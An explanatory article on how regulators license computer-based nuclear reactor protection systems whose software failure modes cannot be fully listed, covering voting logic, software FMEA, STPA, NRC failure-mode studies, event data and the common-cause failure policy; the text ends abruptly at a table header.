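# Licensing digital safety systems whose software failure modes are incompletely known, and approving them in stages

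## Background: digital protection systems and why their failures are hard to predict

A reactor protection system detects dangerous conditions in a nuclear power plant and shuts the reactor down or starts safety equipment such as emergency cooling pumps. It is separate from the control system, which keeps the plant within its normal limits, and it takes no action while the plant runs normally. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a study for the British government's nuclear safety advisers, reports that automatic equipment at Sizewell B, an English power station, is in charge for the first 30 minutes after a dangerous condition begins. Operators cannot override the shutdown during that time.

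Older protection systems consist of analogue circuits and relays. From the early 1980s designers began to put the same decisions into software, and regulators then had to approve equipment whose possible failures nobody could fully list.

### From a pressure sensor to the control rods

In a pressurised water reactor, a vessel called the pressurizer keeps the cooling water at a high enough pressure to stop it boiling. If the turbine stops suddenly, or the steam generators lose their water supply, the plant removes less heat than the reactor produces. The cooling water then heats up and expands, which raises its pressure towards the level that could burst the cooling circuit. The protection system must immediately shut down, or "trip", the reactor when the pressure passes a fixed limit called the setpoint.

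The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, the formal description of an American reactor design by Westinghouse, describes the digital version of this trip. Four sensors measure the pressure, one for each of four redundant channels, which Westinghouse calls divisions. In each division, a converter turns the sensor's signal into a number, and a program compares the number with the setpoint. A reading above the setpoint produces a partial trip, which the division reports to the other three over isolated data links. If at least two of the four divisions show this partial trip, each division sends a trip signal to its own pair of circuit breakers. Once at least two divisions have sent that signal, the breakers cut the power to the coils that hold up the control rods. The rods, which absorb neutrons, then fall into the core under their own weight and stop the chain reaction.

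*Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), compares two-out-of-four logic with the alternatives. If the reactor had only one sensor and it failed low, there would be no trip at all. With two sensors, either of which can trip the reactor, one false high reading causes an unnecessary shutdown, and testing one sensor leaves only the other to protect the reactor. Two-out-of-three logic tolerates a single failure in either direction, but staff must put a channel in the tripped state before testing it, and one more signal, true or false, then shuts the reactor down. With a fourth channel, staff can bypass one for testing and still have two-out-of-three logic.

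The manual describes an older analogue design, in which comparators and relays perform the functions that software performs in the AP1000. The relays hold the breakers closed only while powered, so a total loss of power trips the reactor.

Redundancy makes the system much less likely to fail if the channels break down independently. Suppose each channel has a one in a hundred chance of being dead when the pressure rises, regardless of the state of the others. The vote fails only if at least three of the four are dead at once. The probability of that is 4 × (0.01)³ × 0.99 + (0.01)⁴, or about four in a million.

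### Random breakdown and faults already in the program

That calculation holds only if the channels fail independently. This assumption is often reasonable for analogue channels, because capacitors dry out and contacts corrode, each at its own unpredictable time, and three channels will seldom fail in the same week. Brazendale (1995) calls these random hardware faults and distinguishes them from systematic faults, which are errors in specification or design that make a device fail under a particular combination of inputs.

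Software has only the second kind, because it does not wear out. It fails when an input reaches a fault that was there from the start or was introduced in a later change, and it fails on that input every time until somebody corrects the fault. In the AP1000 all four divisions process the trip signals identically, and identical programs contain identical faults. Suppose that a fault in the pressure program blocks the trip on one pressure rise in every thousand. All four divisions then fail together, and none votes for a trip. The probability of a missed trip is therefore at least one in a thousand, about 250 times the figure for independent breakdown, and using ten copies of the program instead of four would not reduce it. A fault with a very narrow trigger might affect only one division, because the four sensors never read exactly alike. But it would be unwise to count on this, since in a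 real pressure rise all four readings climb through the same range within moments of each other.

A single fault in digital equipment may also affect several different trips. Liu and Ma of Idaho National Laboratory point out in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026), a study for the NRC, that analogue plants typically give each calculation its own circuit, while digital plants run many calculations on shared computers, sometimes with common software modules.

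Testing is less effective at finding faults in software than in a bridge, as Littlewood and colleagues explain. A bridge that carries ten tonnes will usually carry nine, so a single test covers a whole range of loads. But a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a slightly different one, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012) describes a computer in one of the shutdown systems at Darlington, a Canadian nuclear station, with 84 inputs and about 40,000 lines of code. If each input were just an on-off switch, there would be 2⁸⁴ combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 600 billion years. The real inputs include continuous measurements, and their timing matters too.

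Engineers also cannot predict software failures from the parts as easily as they can with relays. The components of a traditional system fail in a few well-known ways, so an analyst can trace each failure to its effect on the plant in advance. For software, Littlewood and colleagues judge the possible failure modes "extremely difficult to bound", and they would assume that any program of reasonable size contains faults. Sometimes the designers make wrong assumptions about the conditions in which the software will run. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because it reused Ariane 4 software, which then received flight conditions outside those it was written for.

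Correcting a program changes its design and may add a new fault, whereas replacing a worn relay restores the system to its earlier state. American telephone engineers once made a change to their switching software that they thought was too small to need testing, and it brought down the eastern seaboard's long-distance network for several hours.

### Terms, and the scale of reliability

A few terms carry most of the argument in licensing. The examples below all use the high-pressure trip.

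| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A defect already present in the software or its requirements | The program mishandles a reading that arrives during a self-test |
| Failure | An occasion on which the system does not do its job | Pressure passes the setpoint during a self-test and no trip follows |
| Failure mode | A distinct way of failing | No trip, a late trip, or a trip without need |
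| Demand | An occasion on which the system must act | The turbine stops at full power and pressure climbs to the setpoint |
| Probability of failure on demand | The chance that the system fails to act correctly when a demand occurs | One missed trip in 1,000 demands, on average |
| Common-cause failure | Failure of several redundant channels at once for one shared reason | All four divisions miss the same pressure rise |
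| Diversity | Different technology, design or teams for two systems, so that one fault is unlikely to defeat both | A relay system stands behind the computers |
| Operational profile | The range of inputs in real use, and how often each occurs | Many pressure rises after turbine trips, very few after pipe breaks |

Probability applies to systematic failures, though the word "systematic" can suggest otherwise. A given input always produces the same result, but nobody knows which inputs a program will receive in the coming years, or which untried ones would trigger a fault. Littlewood and colleagues therefore hold that a probability is the only honest way to express confidence in a program. For a protection system, which acts only occasionally, the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand. Engineers rate a control system, which acts continuously, by its failures per hour or per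 year.

Licensing expresses the probability that a protection system fails on demand in powers of ten, where 10⁻³ means one failure in a thousand demands on average. At Sizewell B, the computer-based primary system had to meet 10⁻³ and the hard-wired secondary system behind it had to meet 10⁻⁴. The 10⁻³ requirement covered only failures to trip the reactor and keep it safe afterwards. Unnecessary trips had a separate requirement because they also affect safety, though less.

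Such a figure must be multiplied by the rate of demands to show how often the system would fail when needed. If a plant needed a pressure trip once a year, a system with a 10⁻³ probability of failure on demand would miss one about every thousand years. The British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes the reverse calculation in *Safety systems* (2024). An assessor starts from the accident frequency that the public can tolerate and compares it with the frequency of demands to find how reliable the protection must be. For the highest of its three classes of system, ONR expects a probability of failure on demand between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵.

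Computer-based systems get less credit for reliability. In *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR starts from a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹ per demand, or nearly one failure in three demands, unless the operator can justify a lower figure. It regards 10⁻⁴ as the lowest that anyone can justify for a single computer-based system with present techniques. Most of the work of licensing goes into justifying a figure closer to 10⁻⁴.

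### Why plants went digital all the same

Nuclear plants turned to digital protection systems mainly because manufacturers stopped producing analogue parts, which made spares for ageing plants scarce and expensive. For new plants, Littlewood and colleagues expected by 1998 that manufacturers would soon sell only reactors that depended on safety-critical computers. In the United States, the Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program, a research effort to keep existing reactors running, has been drawing up requirements for a common digital platform to take over the protection functions of boiling-water plants.

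Unlike relays, computers can also check themselves. A digital channel can test its own memory and processor continuously, and a watchdog timer can force a safe response if the program hangs. The Canadian CANDU reactors, among the first to use computers for trip decisions, had accumulated 288 computer-years of operation by 1991. Every computer failure in that time was safe, meaning that it made a needless trip more likely but did not block a needed one. About one in four failures in the conventional parts of the same systems was potentially unsafe. This record is good evidence that self-checks catch hardware failures, but much weaker evidence about software, because a fault triggered only by a rare input could have gone undetected for all 288 computer-years.

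ONR warns that self-checking tests may also interfere with the safety function when the same processor runs both. A fault in the emergency load sequencers at Turkey Point in Florida could have caused such interference.

### Who grants permission, and who must prove what

Three national regulators recur in the history of these systems. The NRC is the American regulator. In Britain, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, part of the Health and Safety Executive, dealt with Sizewell B, and ONR took over from it in 2011. Canada's regulator was the Atomic Energy Control Board when Darlington sought approval, and is now the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission.

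ONR and the Canadian commission belong to the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, a group of eleven regulators and technical bodies that publishes agreed positions, most recently in *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026). The NRC attends the group's meetings and reprints the document as a technical reference, but does not endorse it for regulatory use.

A licence is legal permission to build or operate a nuclear plant, and it is valid only while the licensee meets its conditions. The regulator normally assesses the protection system as part of the plant, or as a change to a plant that is already licensed, rather than licensing it separately. In the United States, the binding requirements are in laws, NRC regulations, orders and the licence itself, while the NRC's technical reports are not binding. In Britain, several licence conditions together require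 the licensee to produce a safety case, which is the argument and evidence that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. "Reasonably practicable" means that the licensee must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is out of proportion to the gain.

The burden of proof lies with the licensee, so the regulator has to decide whether the licensee's case is good enough but does not have to find the fault itself. It usually does this by sampling. At Darlington, the Canadian regulator first agreed in principle to how the utility would develop the software, then checked selected parts of the verification. The Task Force wants the licensee and regulator to agree at the very start what evidence the licensee will produce, when, and how it will support the case. Its members attribute costly delays in several past projects to deficiencies that better coordinated development and assessment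 could have reduced.

Before a protection system enters service, a regulator must decide whether it will fail rarely enough, even though nobody can list all its faults or test all its inputs. Years of operation would show how often it fails, but they can begin only after the regulator permits the system to operate.

Applicants and regulators deal with this in roughly the following order. The applicant lists the failure modes it can foresee and designs the system so that an unforeseen one does limited harm. It then shows how its engineers built and checked the software, and estimates the probability of failure on demand. The regulator grants approval in stages and decides what operating experience is required for the next stage. The Task Force holds that its positions still apply to artificial intelligence in nuclear plants, so the same steps will now be tested on AI components there and in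 other regulated industries, and later on general-purpose AI, which has no fixed list of demands to start from.

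## Listing the ways the software can fail

An assessor of a digital protection system starts with the applicant's list of failure modes. Designers build defences against these failures and risk analysts include them in their models, so an omission from the list carries through the rest of the safety case. In the United States, the list normally comes from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which an analyst takes each part of the system in turn, records how it could fail, and works out the consequences. According to the NRC's *Research Information Letter 1002*, a staff report on the failure modes of digital safety systems, FMEA is the only method for identifying failure modes that American regulations and guidance require or endorse. The regulations and guidance set no criteria for its format or content, so reviewers must judge each analysis separately.

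### One trip function, part by part

To analyze the high-pressure trip, for example, the analyst first writes down the job of one division, which is to report a partial trip to the other three promptly once the pressure passes the setpoint. She then divides the equipment into parts and gives each failure mode a row in a worksheet. In that row she traces the effect from the part to the division to the whole system, and notes how someone would discover the failure.

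The failure modes below come from a list by the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Liu and Ma reproduce the list in their 2026 study for the NRC. The effects assume a two-out-of-four vote and a watchdog timer that forces a partial trip.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect in its own division | Effect on the reactor trip | How staff would notice |
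|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Signal fails low | The division never votes for a trip | Any two of the other three can still trip the reactor | The reading differs from the other three |
| Converter | Output stuck at zeros | The reading drops to zero and the division never votes | As above | As above |
| Converter | Output stuck at ones | The reading jumps to its maximum and the division votes falsely | One more vote, true or false, trips the reactor | A partial-trip alarm |
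| Microprocessor | Stops updating its output | The old vote stands until the watchdog timer forces a partial trip | The other three can still trip the reactor; after the timer acts, one more vote is enough | A watchdog alarm |
| Memory | False content | A wrong setpoint makes the vote early or late | Any two of the other three can still trip the reactor | A periodic memory check |

In every row, the trip still works, because each failure spoils one vote and leaves three good ones. The analyst has then shown that the system meets the single-failure rule in American regulations, which requires it to do its job after any single detectable failure within it. FMEA suits this equipment well because engineers have long experience of how converters and memories fail, and the parts seldom fail at the same time.

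The program that compares the pressure with the setpoint also needs a row, which is much harder to fill in. Any program can fail by giving the wrong answer, but the effect depends on which inputs cause it to do so, and the analyst does not know which those are. If she did, the developers would already have corrected the fault. The entry "any two of the other three can still trip the reactor" is no longer true, because the other three divisions run the same program.

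She could go further into the program and treat each variable as a part. Suppose there are 500 variables and each can be wrong in four ways: too high, too low, stuck or late. That makes 2,000 rows, which is tedious but possible. But one programming error can corrupt several variables at once, and pairs of variables alone would add about two million rows.

### Six ways of adapting the method to software

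The NRC staff found six versions of FMEA for software, all adapted from methods for hardware. They differ mostly in how closely the analyst looks at the code.

Pete Goddard, an engineer at the car-parts maker TRW, described two versions of the analysis. The coarse version is for early design, when the software is only a set of boxes with assigned functions. In the detailed version, used once the program is at least in outline, the analyst assumes a fault in every variable and every algorithm and traces each one to the outputs. Goddard told the NRC that the detailed version was "becoming moot" because it took so much labour. Bowles and Wan added an intermediate level for the interfaces between modules, and demonstrated all three on a small controller that keeps a ball floating at a set height in a tube. Lutz and Woodhouse applied their version to the requirements for 24 software modules on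 two spacecraft. They found it useful for deciding which requirements to change, but wrote that nobody can compile a complete list of failure modes for software as one can for hardware.

Nathaniel Ozarin argued for analysing the code itself, because a higher-level analysis relies more on what the designers say the program does and less on what it actually does. But Goddard found that analysing code took too much labour, so two other teams tried to automate the work. Hecht and colleagues generated the worksheets from design models. Snooke and colleagues converted source code into a model of how faults spread, fed faulty values into it and recorded which outputs changed. Their tool handled a large part of one language, Java.

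The NRC staff found no sound technical basis for requiring applicants to submit any of the six. In support, they cite a joint study of the same question by the NRC and the French radiation protection institute, IRSN. The study concerned what the two bodies call complex logic, meaning logic for which nobody can practicably verify every behaviour. In the method's favour, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute applied software FMEA to a small, critical module and found a defect that testing and formal verification could not find, though the institute does not claim that the technique would scale up to a whole protection system.

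Automation has had limited success on plant equipment as well. An NRC project used an automated FMEA tool to build a reliability model of a digital feedwater control system, which regulates the water that the plant turns into steam. Liu and Ma's review for the NRC concludes that the traditional methods in that project handled hardware failures adequately, but not software timing errors or interactions between components.

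Goddard told the NRC that the purpose of software FMEA was to demonstrate that if something goes wrong, the architecture will detect the problem and handle it safely. He did not expect it to verify the quality of a program. That is a reasonable use for a reactor trip, where the system can reach a safe state by dropping the rods. An assessor can therefore accept a software FMEA as evidence about the design, but should not read it as a complete account of what the program might do.

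### The American search for a complete list

The NRC's attempt to obtain a complete list began with a complaint from its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the agency's commissioners. In April 2008 the committee reviewed draft guidance on risk assessments for digital systems in new reactors. The NRC's *Research Information Letter 1001* explains that the committee was concerned that estimates of how often digital systems fail might be of little use to safety reviewers while so little was known about how they fail. The committee gave a short list of examples, including a program crashing, hanging, answering late and answering wrongly, and asked the staff to produce a comprehensive list.

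The committee presented its case to the commissioners on 5 June 2008. Three weeks later, the commissioners directed the staff to report progress in identifying and analysing digital failure modes, and to discuss whether such an analysis could help quantify risk. The staff planned to reply in three letters.

For the first letter, the NRC consulted people outside the nuclear industry. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, acting as a neutral party, interviewed more than 30 specialists in seven countries, experienced in fields such as spaceflight, railways and medical devices. Ten of them then met for a two-day clinic in 2010. The organisers told them to assume that the developers had followed good practice throughout, so that they would focus on the uncertainties that remain even then. The experts thought that no one could credibly claim complete certainty about the safety of systems as complex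 as those in new American applications. They also concluded that neither testing nor an audit of the development process can give adequate assurance on its own.

The clinic did not produce a list of failure modes, and several experts doubted that anyone could. Michael Holloway of NASA told the NRC that with any moderately complex system "you can never be sure that you've got a comprehensive set". The staff then reviewed more than 150 documents, consulted further specialists, and presented the results in the second letter.

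The staff found eleven sets of failure modes, labelled A to K. One was the advisory committee's example list, and others came from car makers' engineers, NASA's anomaly databases and surveys of industrial instruments. They used the French institute's set as their reference because it was the most informative. It lists four ways a software module can fail: it performs its function at the wrong time, it produces a wrong value, it does something unwanted, or it interferes with another module. Most entries in the other ten sets fitted under one of these four, but some did not, including fluctuating and intermittent output.

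From the eleven sets the staff put together a twelfth, Set L, which has nine entries. The examples here are illustrations.

| Failure mode in Set L | Example |
|---|---|
| No output on demand | Pressure passes the setpoint and no trip signal follows |
| Output without demand | The reactor trips at normal pressure |
| Incorrect value | The pressure reading stays at its previous value |
| Output at the wrong time | The trip signal comes two seconds late |
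| Output lasts too long or not long enough | A controller keeps adding water after the level has recovered |
| Intermittent output | A loose connection interrupts the signal |
| Fluttering output | A valve command swings rapidly and damages the valve |
| Interference | A monitoring task holds up the trip calculation |
| Byzantine behaviour, meaning arbitrary behaviour in a distributed system | One division reports a trip to one neighbour and normal pressure to another |

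The boundaries between the listed failure modes depend partly on the judgement of whoever draws them. The staff classify a program crash as a failure to act at the required time in one passage, but as a wrong value in the table beside it. Two careful engineers could easily classify the same event differently.

The NRC staff concluded that Set L could help designers write requirements and help engineers diagnose a system whose performance has degraded, but that it may not be suitable for determining how safe a system is. A system may have critical failure modes that are missing from the set, and some modes in the set may be impossible for that system. A system may also behave dangerously when nothing in it has failed. The staff announced that the NRC would do no further work to identify failure modes, although it would follow other people's research.

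The third letter was to discuss whether failure mode analysis could support risk estimates. The staff expected to finish it in early 2015, but it is unclear whether it ever appeared. The question it was to address remains open. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) conclude in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* that American records still do not allow the kind of routine reliability estimates for digital components that exist for pumps and valves.

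### Sorting failures by level

The eleven sets are difficult partly because they mix failures at different scales. A stuck bit in a converter and a reactor's failure to trip are both failure modes, but the first may cause the second. The NEA's 2015 taxonomy, written for probabilistic risk analysis, separates failure modes into five levels: the whole system, the division, the unit that performs one role within a division, the module, and the basic component.

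Liu and Ma's summary for the NRC is detailed enough to trace one fault upwards through the levels. Among the failure modes of a software module that acquires data is "incorrect validity", which would include marking a bad reading as good. If the pressure module does this with a reading that is too low, the comparison program receives a plausible number below the setpoint and casts no vote. If three or more divisions make the same error, the system fails to actuate. An assessor can check each step in such a chain and ask which safeguard would stop the fault there.

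The software half of the taxonomy is less mature than the hardware half. The contributing organisations sent in more material on hardware, and workshop participants drew up a preliminary software list. The list has no entry for the unit level, so an analyst has to go straight from the division to the module. Contributors also disagreed about common-cause failure, which some treated as a combination of other modes rather than a separate category. Liu and Ma question whether the categories are exhaustive and note that the scheme is harder to apply to control systems, whose functions are more complex and depend on feedback.

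### Starting from the unsafe action

FMEA and the taxonomies both start from something that has failed. NRC staff report that plants were seeing unexpected behaviour from digital systems even after extensive FMEAs, which led the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American electricity industry's research body, to begin examining other methods. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Nancy Leveson developed one alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the accident and works backwards.

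The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as a burst cooling circuit, and the plant conditions that could lead to them. She then draws the system as a set of controllers, human and automatic, with the commands each can give and the information each receives. For every command she considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. With the command to open the trip breakers, these are that:

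- the command does not come when the pressure is too high;
- it comes when the plant does not need it and the shutdown itself adds risk;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it ends before the breakers have opened.

The last step is to look for reasons a controller might act in one of these ways, including reasons that involve no failure. Suppose the requirements tell the software to ignore any reading that rises faster than real pressure could, since a jump like that usually means a broken sensor. A rare accident then raises the pressure faster than the writer of the requirement thought possible. All four divisions discard their readings, exactly as specified, and no trip follows. An FMEA would probably miss this, because no failed part exists to list in the first column. In STPA the analyst has already written down "no trip when the pressure is too high" and has to look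 for ways it could happen.

EPRI built STPA into a larger procedure called Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS). Analysts add the unsafe actions they found with STPA to the plant's fault trees, which are diagrams of how combinations of failures lead to an accident. They can then see which unsafe actions matter most to the plant and concentrate on those.

The NRC was moving in a similar direction. In December 2011 its Office of New Reactors asked the research staff to provide a technical basis for reviewing an applicant's hazard analysis, because the agency had no explicit guidance for this. According to the NRC's draft reply, the request concerned a small modular reactor with new technology in its digital safety system. The resulting letter focuses on hazards that arise from how people develop a system and does not cover how to quantify risk.

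STPA gives the assessor a short, orderly list of unsafe actions. The list of their causes is still open-ended, because somebody has to think of each one, such as the fast pressure rise. STPA makes it more likely that somebody will, because it directs attention to requirements and interactions as well as broken parts.

### What the event records add

Real failures are a check on all these lists. American plants must report significant events to the NRC, and Liu and Ma's study for the NRC brings together three searches of those reports.

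| Period | Reports examined | Digital events confirmed | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1993 | More than 200 | 79 | 30 software errors, 25 errors at the interface with operators, 15 cases of electromagnetic interference, 9 random component failures |
| 2005–2016 | 618 | 97 | 18 potential or confirmed common-cause failures |
| 2016–2023 | 206 | 43 | 23 hardware failures, 20 software failures |

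The 43 recent events are a small group, made up of 20 software failures and 23 hardware failures. Design and modelling errors caused nine of the software failures, incorrect logic settings caused five, wrong configurations or setpoints caused another five, and a poor procedure caused one. An applicant who analysed only the code would therefore miss the half that came from settings and configuration. The most common causes of the hardware failures were design (35 per cent), human error (30 per cent), and ageing and other internal component faults (22 per cent).

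Digital events rose from five in 2016 to eight in 2023. Their share of all reports rose more steeply, from 1.4 to 5.6 per cent, because the total number of reports fell from 364 to 144. Only about 7 per cent of the digital events involved reactor protection, while about 40 per cent involved turbine and feedwater controls.

The classification is uncertain. A second team sorted 62 digital events from 1990–1993 and attributed five to electromagnetic interference, whereas the first team had counted 15.

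A larger database, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also covers less serious events. Liu and Ma found 636 probable digital failures in it for 1997–2023. Of these, 489 involved hardware and 178 involved software, including 31 that involved both. The cause is unknown for 88.5 per cent of the hardware failures and 61.2 per cent of the software failures. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using these records to decide which areas to review, but advise against using them to estimate the probability of each cause.

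The most common failure modes in both databases were loss of function and wrong output, which every taxonomy already contains. The records mainly add causes and places that an analyst might not have considered. A European study, which Liu and Ma also summarise for the NRC, describes emergency diesel generators whose control relays were found, years after installation, to contain embedded software, so nobody had listed that software's failure modes.

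None of these counts gives a failure rate, because a rate also requires the number of opportunities to fail, which the reports don't include. If a certain kind of trip software had failed twice, its failure rate would be one in 50 demands if there had been 100 demands, but one in 50,000 if there had been 100,000. The industry database records demands and running hours for pumps, valves and generators but not for software, and it omits digital components that have never failed.

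In commercial aviation, a software failure rate can be estimated because the total hours of service are known. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found 67 computer-related incidents in about 336 million hours, or roughly two failures per ten million hours. This is a lower bound, because reporting was voluntary. It is also of little use for estimating how often a particular reactor system will fail. The NRC staff warn that past frequencies are a poor guide to a complex safety system, because systems and their surroundings differ so much.

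### The load sequencers at Turkey Point

EPRI's review of events from 1987 to 2006 examined 49 that involved safety systems. In 27 of them, the same defect was present in more than one redundant channel, but no whole safety system failed from a common cause. Only one potential common-cause failure was linked to software. Liu and Ma's summary for the NRC describes it as a design flaw in an automatic self-test that could have blocked safety injection signals under certain conditions. They do not name the plant, but the description fits the 1994 load sequencer fault at Turkey Point.

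Safety injection pumps water into the reactor after a leak. A load sequencer starts the emergency pumps one after another so that they do not overload the diesel generators. The sequencers also tested themselves, and the flaw was in the connection between self-testing and starting the pumps. Operators could still have started the equipment by hand.

A fault of this kind is hard to find by testing because each function works when tested separately. The NRC staff say that two modules that interfere with each other may each meet their specifications and even pass an integrated test, since no integrated test covers every combination. If the self-test blocks real signals 5 per cent of the time, a tester who sends ten signals at random moments has a 60 per cent chance of seeing all ten succeed. If the test procedure switches the self-test off first, all ten will succeed every time.

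Set L covers this fault twice. "Interference" describes the self-test's effect on the sequencer, and "no output on demand" describes the effect on the plant. The NEA's taxonomy would class it as failure to actuate at system level, and STPA as a command that is not given when needed. All three lists therefore cover the fault, yet an analyst could have had all three and still missed it, because nothing in them identifies the self-test as a place to look. To find the fault, she would have had to take the entry "interference" and check every other task that shares the processor, including those the designers had added to make the system safer.

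### What the assessor can write down

The assessor can ask the applicant to group the listed failures by how well each is understood. One group contains failures with a known cause and a traced effect, such as a sensor that fails low. Each of these should have a safeguard, and the assessor can check that it works.

Another part of the list contains failures that the applicant can describe only by their effect on the system's output. "The pressure program gives no trip signal, for a reason not identified" is a legitimate entry. Nobody can say which inputs would trigger this failure, but engineers can calculate what would happen to the plant if it occurred.

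Some engineers would say that this second part is all the assessor needs. The NRC staff found that many aerospace and car companies use only two or three general failure modes in the early stages of design: the function is absent when required, present when not required, or incorrect. There is a good argument that such a list is complete for a single trip signal. The signal is either on or off, and at any moment the plant either needs it or does not, so any software fault can make the signal wrong in only two ways, off when needed or on when not needed. A late trip is the first kind, because the signal stays off for a while after it is needed.

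This is an advantage because engineers can plan for a fault's consequences without knowing the fault. The advantage shrinks as the system does more. Suppose one set of computers controls the reactor trip and ten other safety actions, each of which may be correct, absent, late or spurious. That gives about four million combinations, and some mixed ones, such as starting a pump while its valve stays shut, could be worse than no action at all. A list of outputs also omits interference with other systems' equipment. The NRC staff judged that two or three general failure modes gave too little information to assure the safety of systems with more software and more interconnections than those already in service.

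The output list also doesn't show how likely each failure is. A program that misses one trip in ten has the same failure modes as one that misses one in a hundred thousand. To tell them apart, the assessor needs other evidence from the way the developers built and checked the software, and from tests and service records.

The list should also include an explicit entry for failures the applicant has not thought of. For the pressure trip, this entry would cover requirements that are wrong for some rare accident, interactions between tasks that nobody has examined, and software inside bought-in parts. The applicant cannot trace the effects of these unidentified failures, but it can state which of its assumptions would have to be wrong for such a failure to matter, and which other equipment would protect the plant if those assumptions were wrong.

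## Limiting the harm from a failure nobody foresaw

Engineers cannot remove the cause of a failure that nobody has thought of, but they can work out what the plant would do if the software stopped working altogether. Regulators therefore tell applicants to assume that some unknown fault disables all the redundant channels at once, and to show that other equipment, or the plant's physical margins, would still protect the public.

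The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which instructs the agency's reviewers, states that, except for a few simple devices, digital systems cannot be fully tested and their failure mechanisms cannot "be completely known". The concern predates protection software. In 1969 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for failures that could disable redundant equipment at the same time.

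### The four points of 1993

The NRC's commissioners set the American policy for digital systems on 21 July 1993, in an instruction to their staff numbered SRM-SECY-93-087. Slides from a later NRC public meeting reproduce its four points, which say in substance:

1. The applicant must assess the defence in depth and diversity of the proposed system, and show that it has dealt with vulnerabilities to common-cause failure.
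2. The applicant must analyse each postulated common-cause failure for every event in the accident analysis of the plant's safety report. It uses best-estimate methods, which means realistic assumptions, and must show adequate diversity for each event.
3. If a postulated failure could disable a safety function, a diverse means must perform the same function or a different one. The applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to disable both. The diverse means may be a non-safety system if its quality is good enough.
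4. The main control room must have displays and controls, independent of the safety computers and diverse from them, with which operators can start the critical safety functions by hand.

The commissioners softened the staff's draft. They classed common-cause software failure as a "beyond design-basis" event, one too unlikely for the plant's full design rules to cover. Applicants must therefore still assume that such a failure happens, but can use realistic assumptions in the rest of the analysis. The commissioners also dropped the requirement that the backup controls be "safety grade", the strictest quality class, and turned the staff's demand for hardwired controls into general guidance.

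### One accident, worked through

Suppose the main feedwater pumps, which supply the steam generators, stop while a reactor is at full power, and the pressure climbs towards the setpoint. American rules call this an anticipated operational occurrence, meaning an event that a plant should expect at least once in its life.

The analyst first divides the digital system into blocks. A block is a piece of equipment or software, such as a computer, a network or a shared subroutine, whose internal failures she can credibly assume will not spread beyond it. She then supposes that one fault disables every copy of a block. If the four divisions use the same comparison routine for the pressure, temperature and steam generator level trips, she has to assume that none of those trips will work. If the same routine also starts the emergency feedwater pumps, she has to assume that they will not start either.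 She may assume that blocks of a different design work as intended.

Next she calculates how the plant would behave. She may use the power, temperatures and flows that the plant would probably have, instead of the pessimistic conditions used in ordinary accident analysis. She may also count on any equipment that the software failure doesn't affect, and need not assume an unrelated failure at the same time, such as the loss of the outside electricity supply.

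She compares the result with fixed limits. For an anticipated occurrence, the cooling circuit must stay intact and any radiation release must stay within 10 per cent of the site's dose guideline. For a rarer and more severe accident, the release may reach the full guideline, but both the cooling circuit and the containment building must stay intact.

Suppose the calculation shows that two minutes after the pumps stop, the pressure could burst the circuit. The applicant then needs a diverse means of acting, and the NRC accepts three kinds.

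- **The operators.** A human-factors study has to show that the crew can act reliably in the time available. If they need five minutes to recognise the problem and press the button, the manual trip does not count for this event, though it might for a slow leak. The button should connect downstream of the computers, so that a fault in them cannot block it.
- **Existing equipment.** Some American plants have a separate system for the case where an anticipated event occurs and the reactor fails to trip. The applicant can rely on it if it responds to this particular event and does not share the fault.
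- **A new backup.** This could be a set of relays that trips the reactor on high pressure and starts the emergency feedwater.

With the backup in the model, she repeats the calculation and then moves on to the next event in the safety report.

An applicant may leave a weakness uncorrected if it can justify doing so. For example, if the software failed when a large pipe broke, operators would have very little time to act. The applicant could argue that the pipe would leak before it broke and that operators would notice the leak. It could support this with studies of how such pipes crack and how well the leak detectors work.

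Applicants can also avoid the analysis by showing that a common-cause failure needs no further consideration. They can do this by building the digital system from diverse parts that can each perform the safety function alone and that share no power supply, memory or maintenance tools whose failure could defeat them all. They can also do it by testing, but the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. The Darlington computer, with 84 inputs, has too many to qualify this way. The NRC will also consider other measures case by case, such as a watchdog timer that does not depend on the system's software and puts the equipment in its safe state.

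A safety system that acts wrongly can be worse than one that does not act at all. If one division of the emergency cooling starts when it isn't needed while the display reports that the whole system has started, operators may take longer to understand the problem than if nothing had started. Reviewers therefore also consider partial and unneeded actions with false indications. They treat an unneeded action as the start of an event and do not assume that another accident is happening at the same time.

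### What a risk argument may now replace

The NRC approved several digital systems under the 1993 policy, including protection systems for the Oconee and Diablo Canyon plants and the AP1000 design. But point 3 gave little flexibility to applicants who thought a particular backup would hardly reduce the risk. In 2009 the industry proposed using risk information to justify omitting diverse actuation systems, and the NRC staff reaffirmed the existing policy.

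The staff changed their position in August 2022. Dorman (2022), then the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (SECY-22-0076) to let applicants argue from risk even for the most safety-significant systems. Dorman cited the maturity of digital design, of guidance on risk-informed decisions, and of the checks on plant risk models. The commissioners approved the proposal with edits on 25 May 2023. In *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Veil (2023) sent the new text to staff and confirmed that any part of the 1993 policy it left unchanged remained in force. Revision 9 of the branch technical position followed in May 2024.

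| Requirement | What a risk argument can do |
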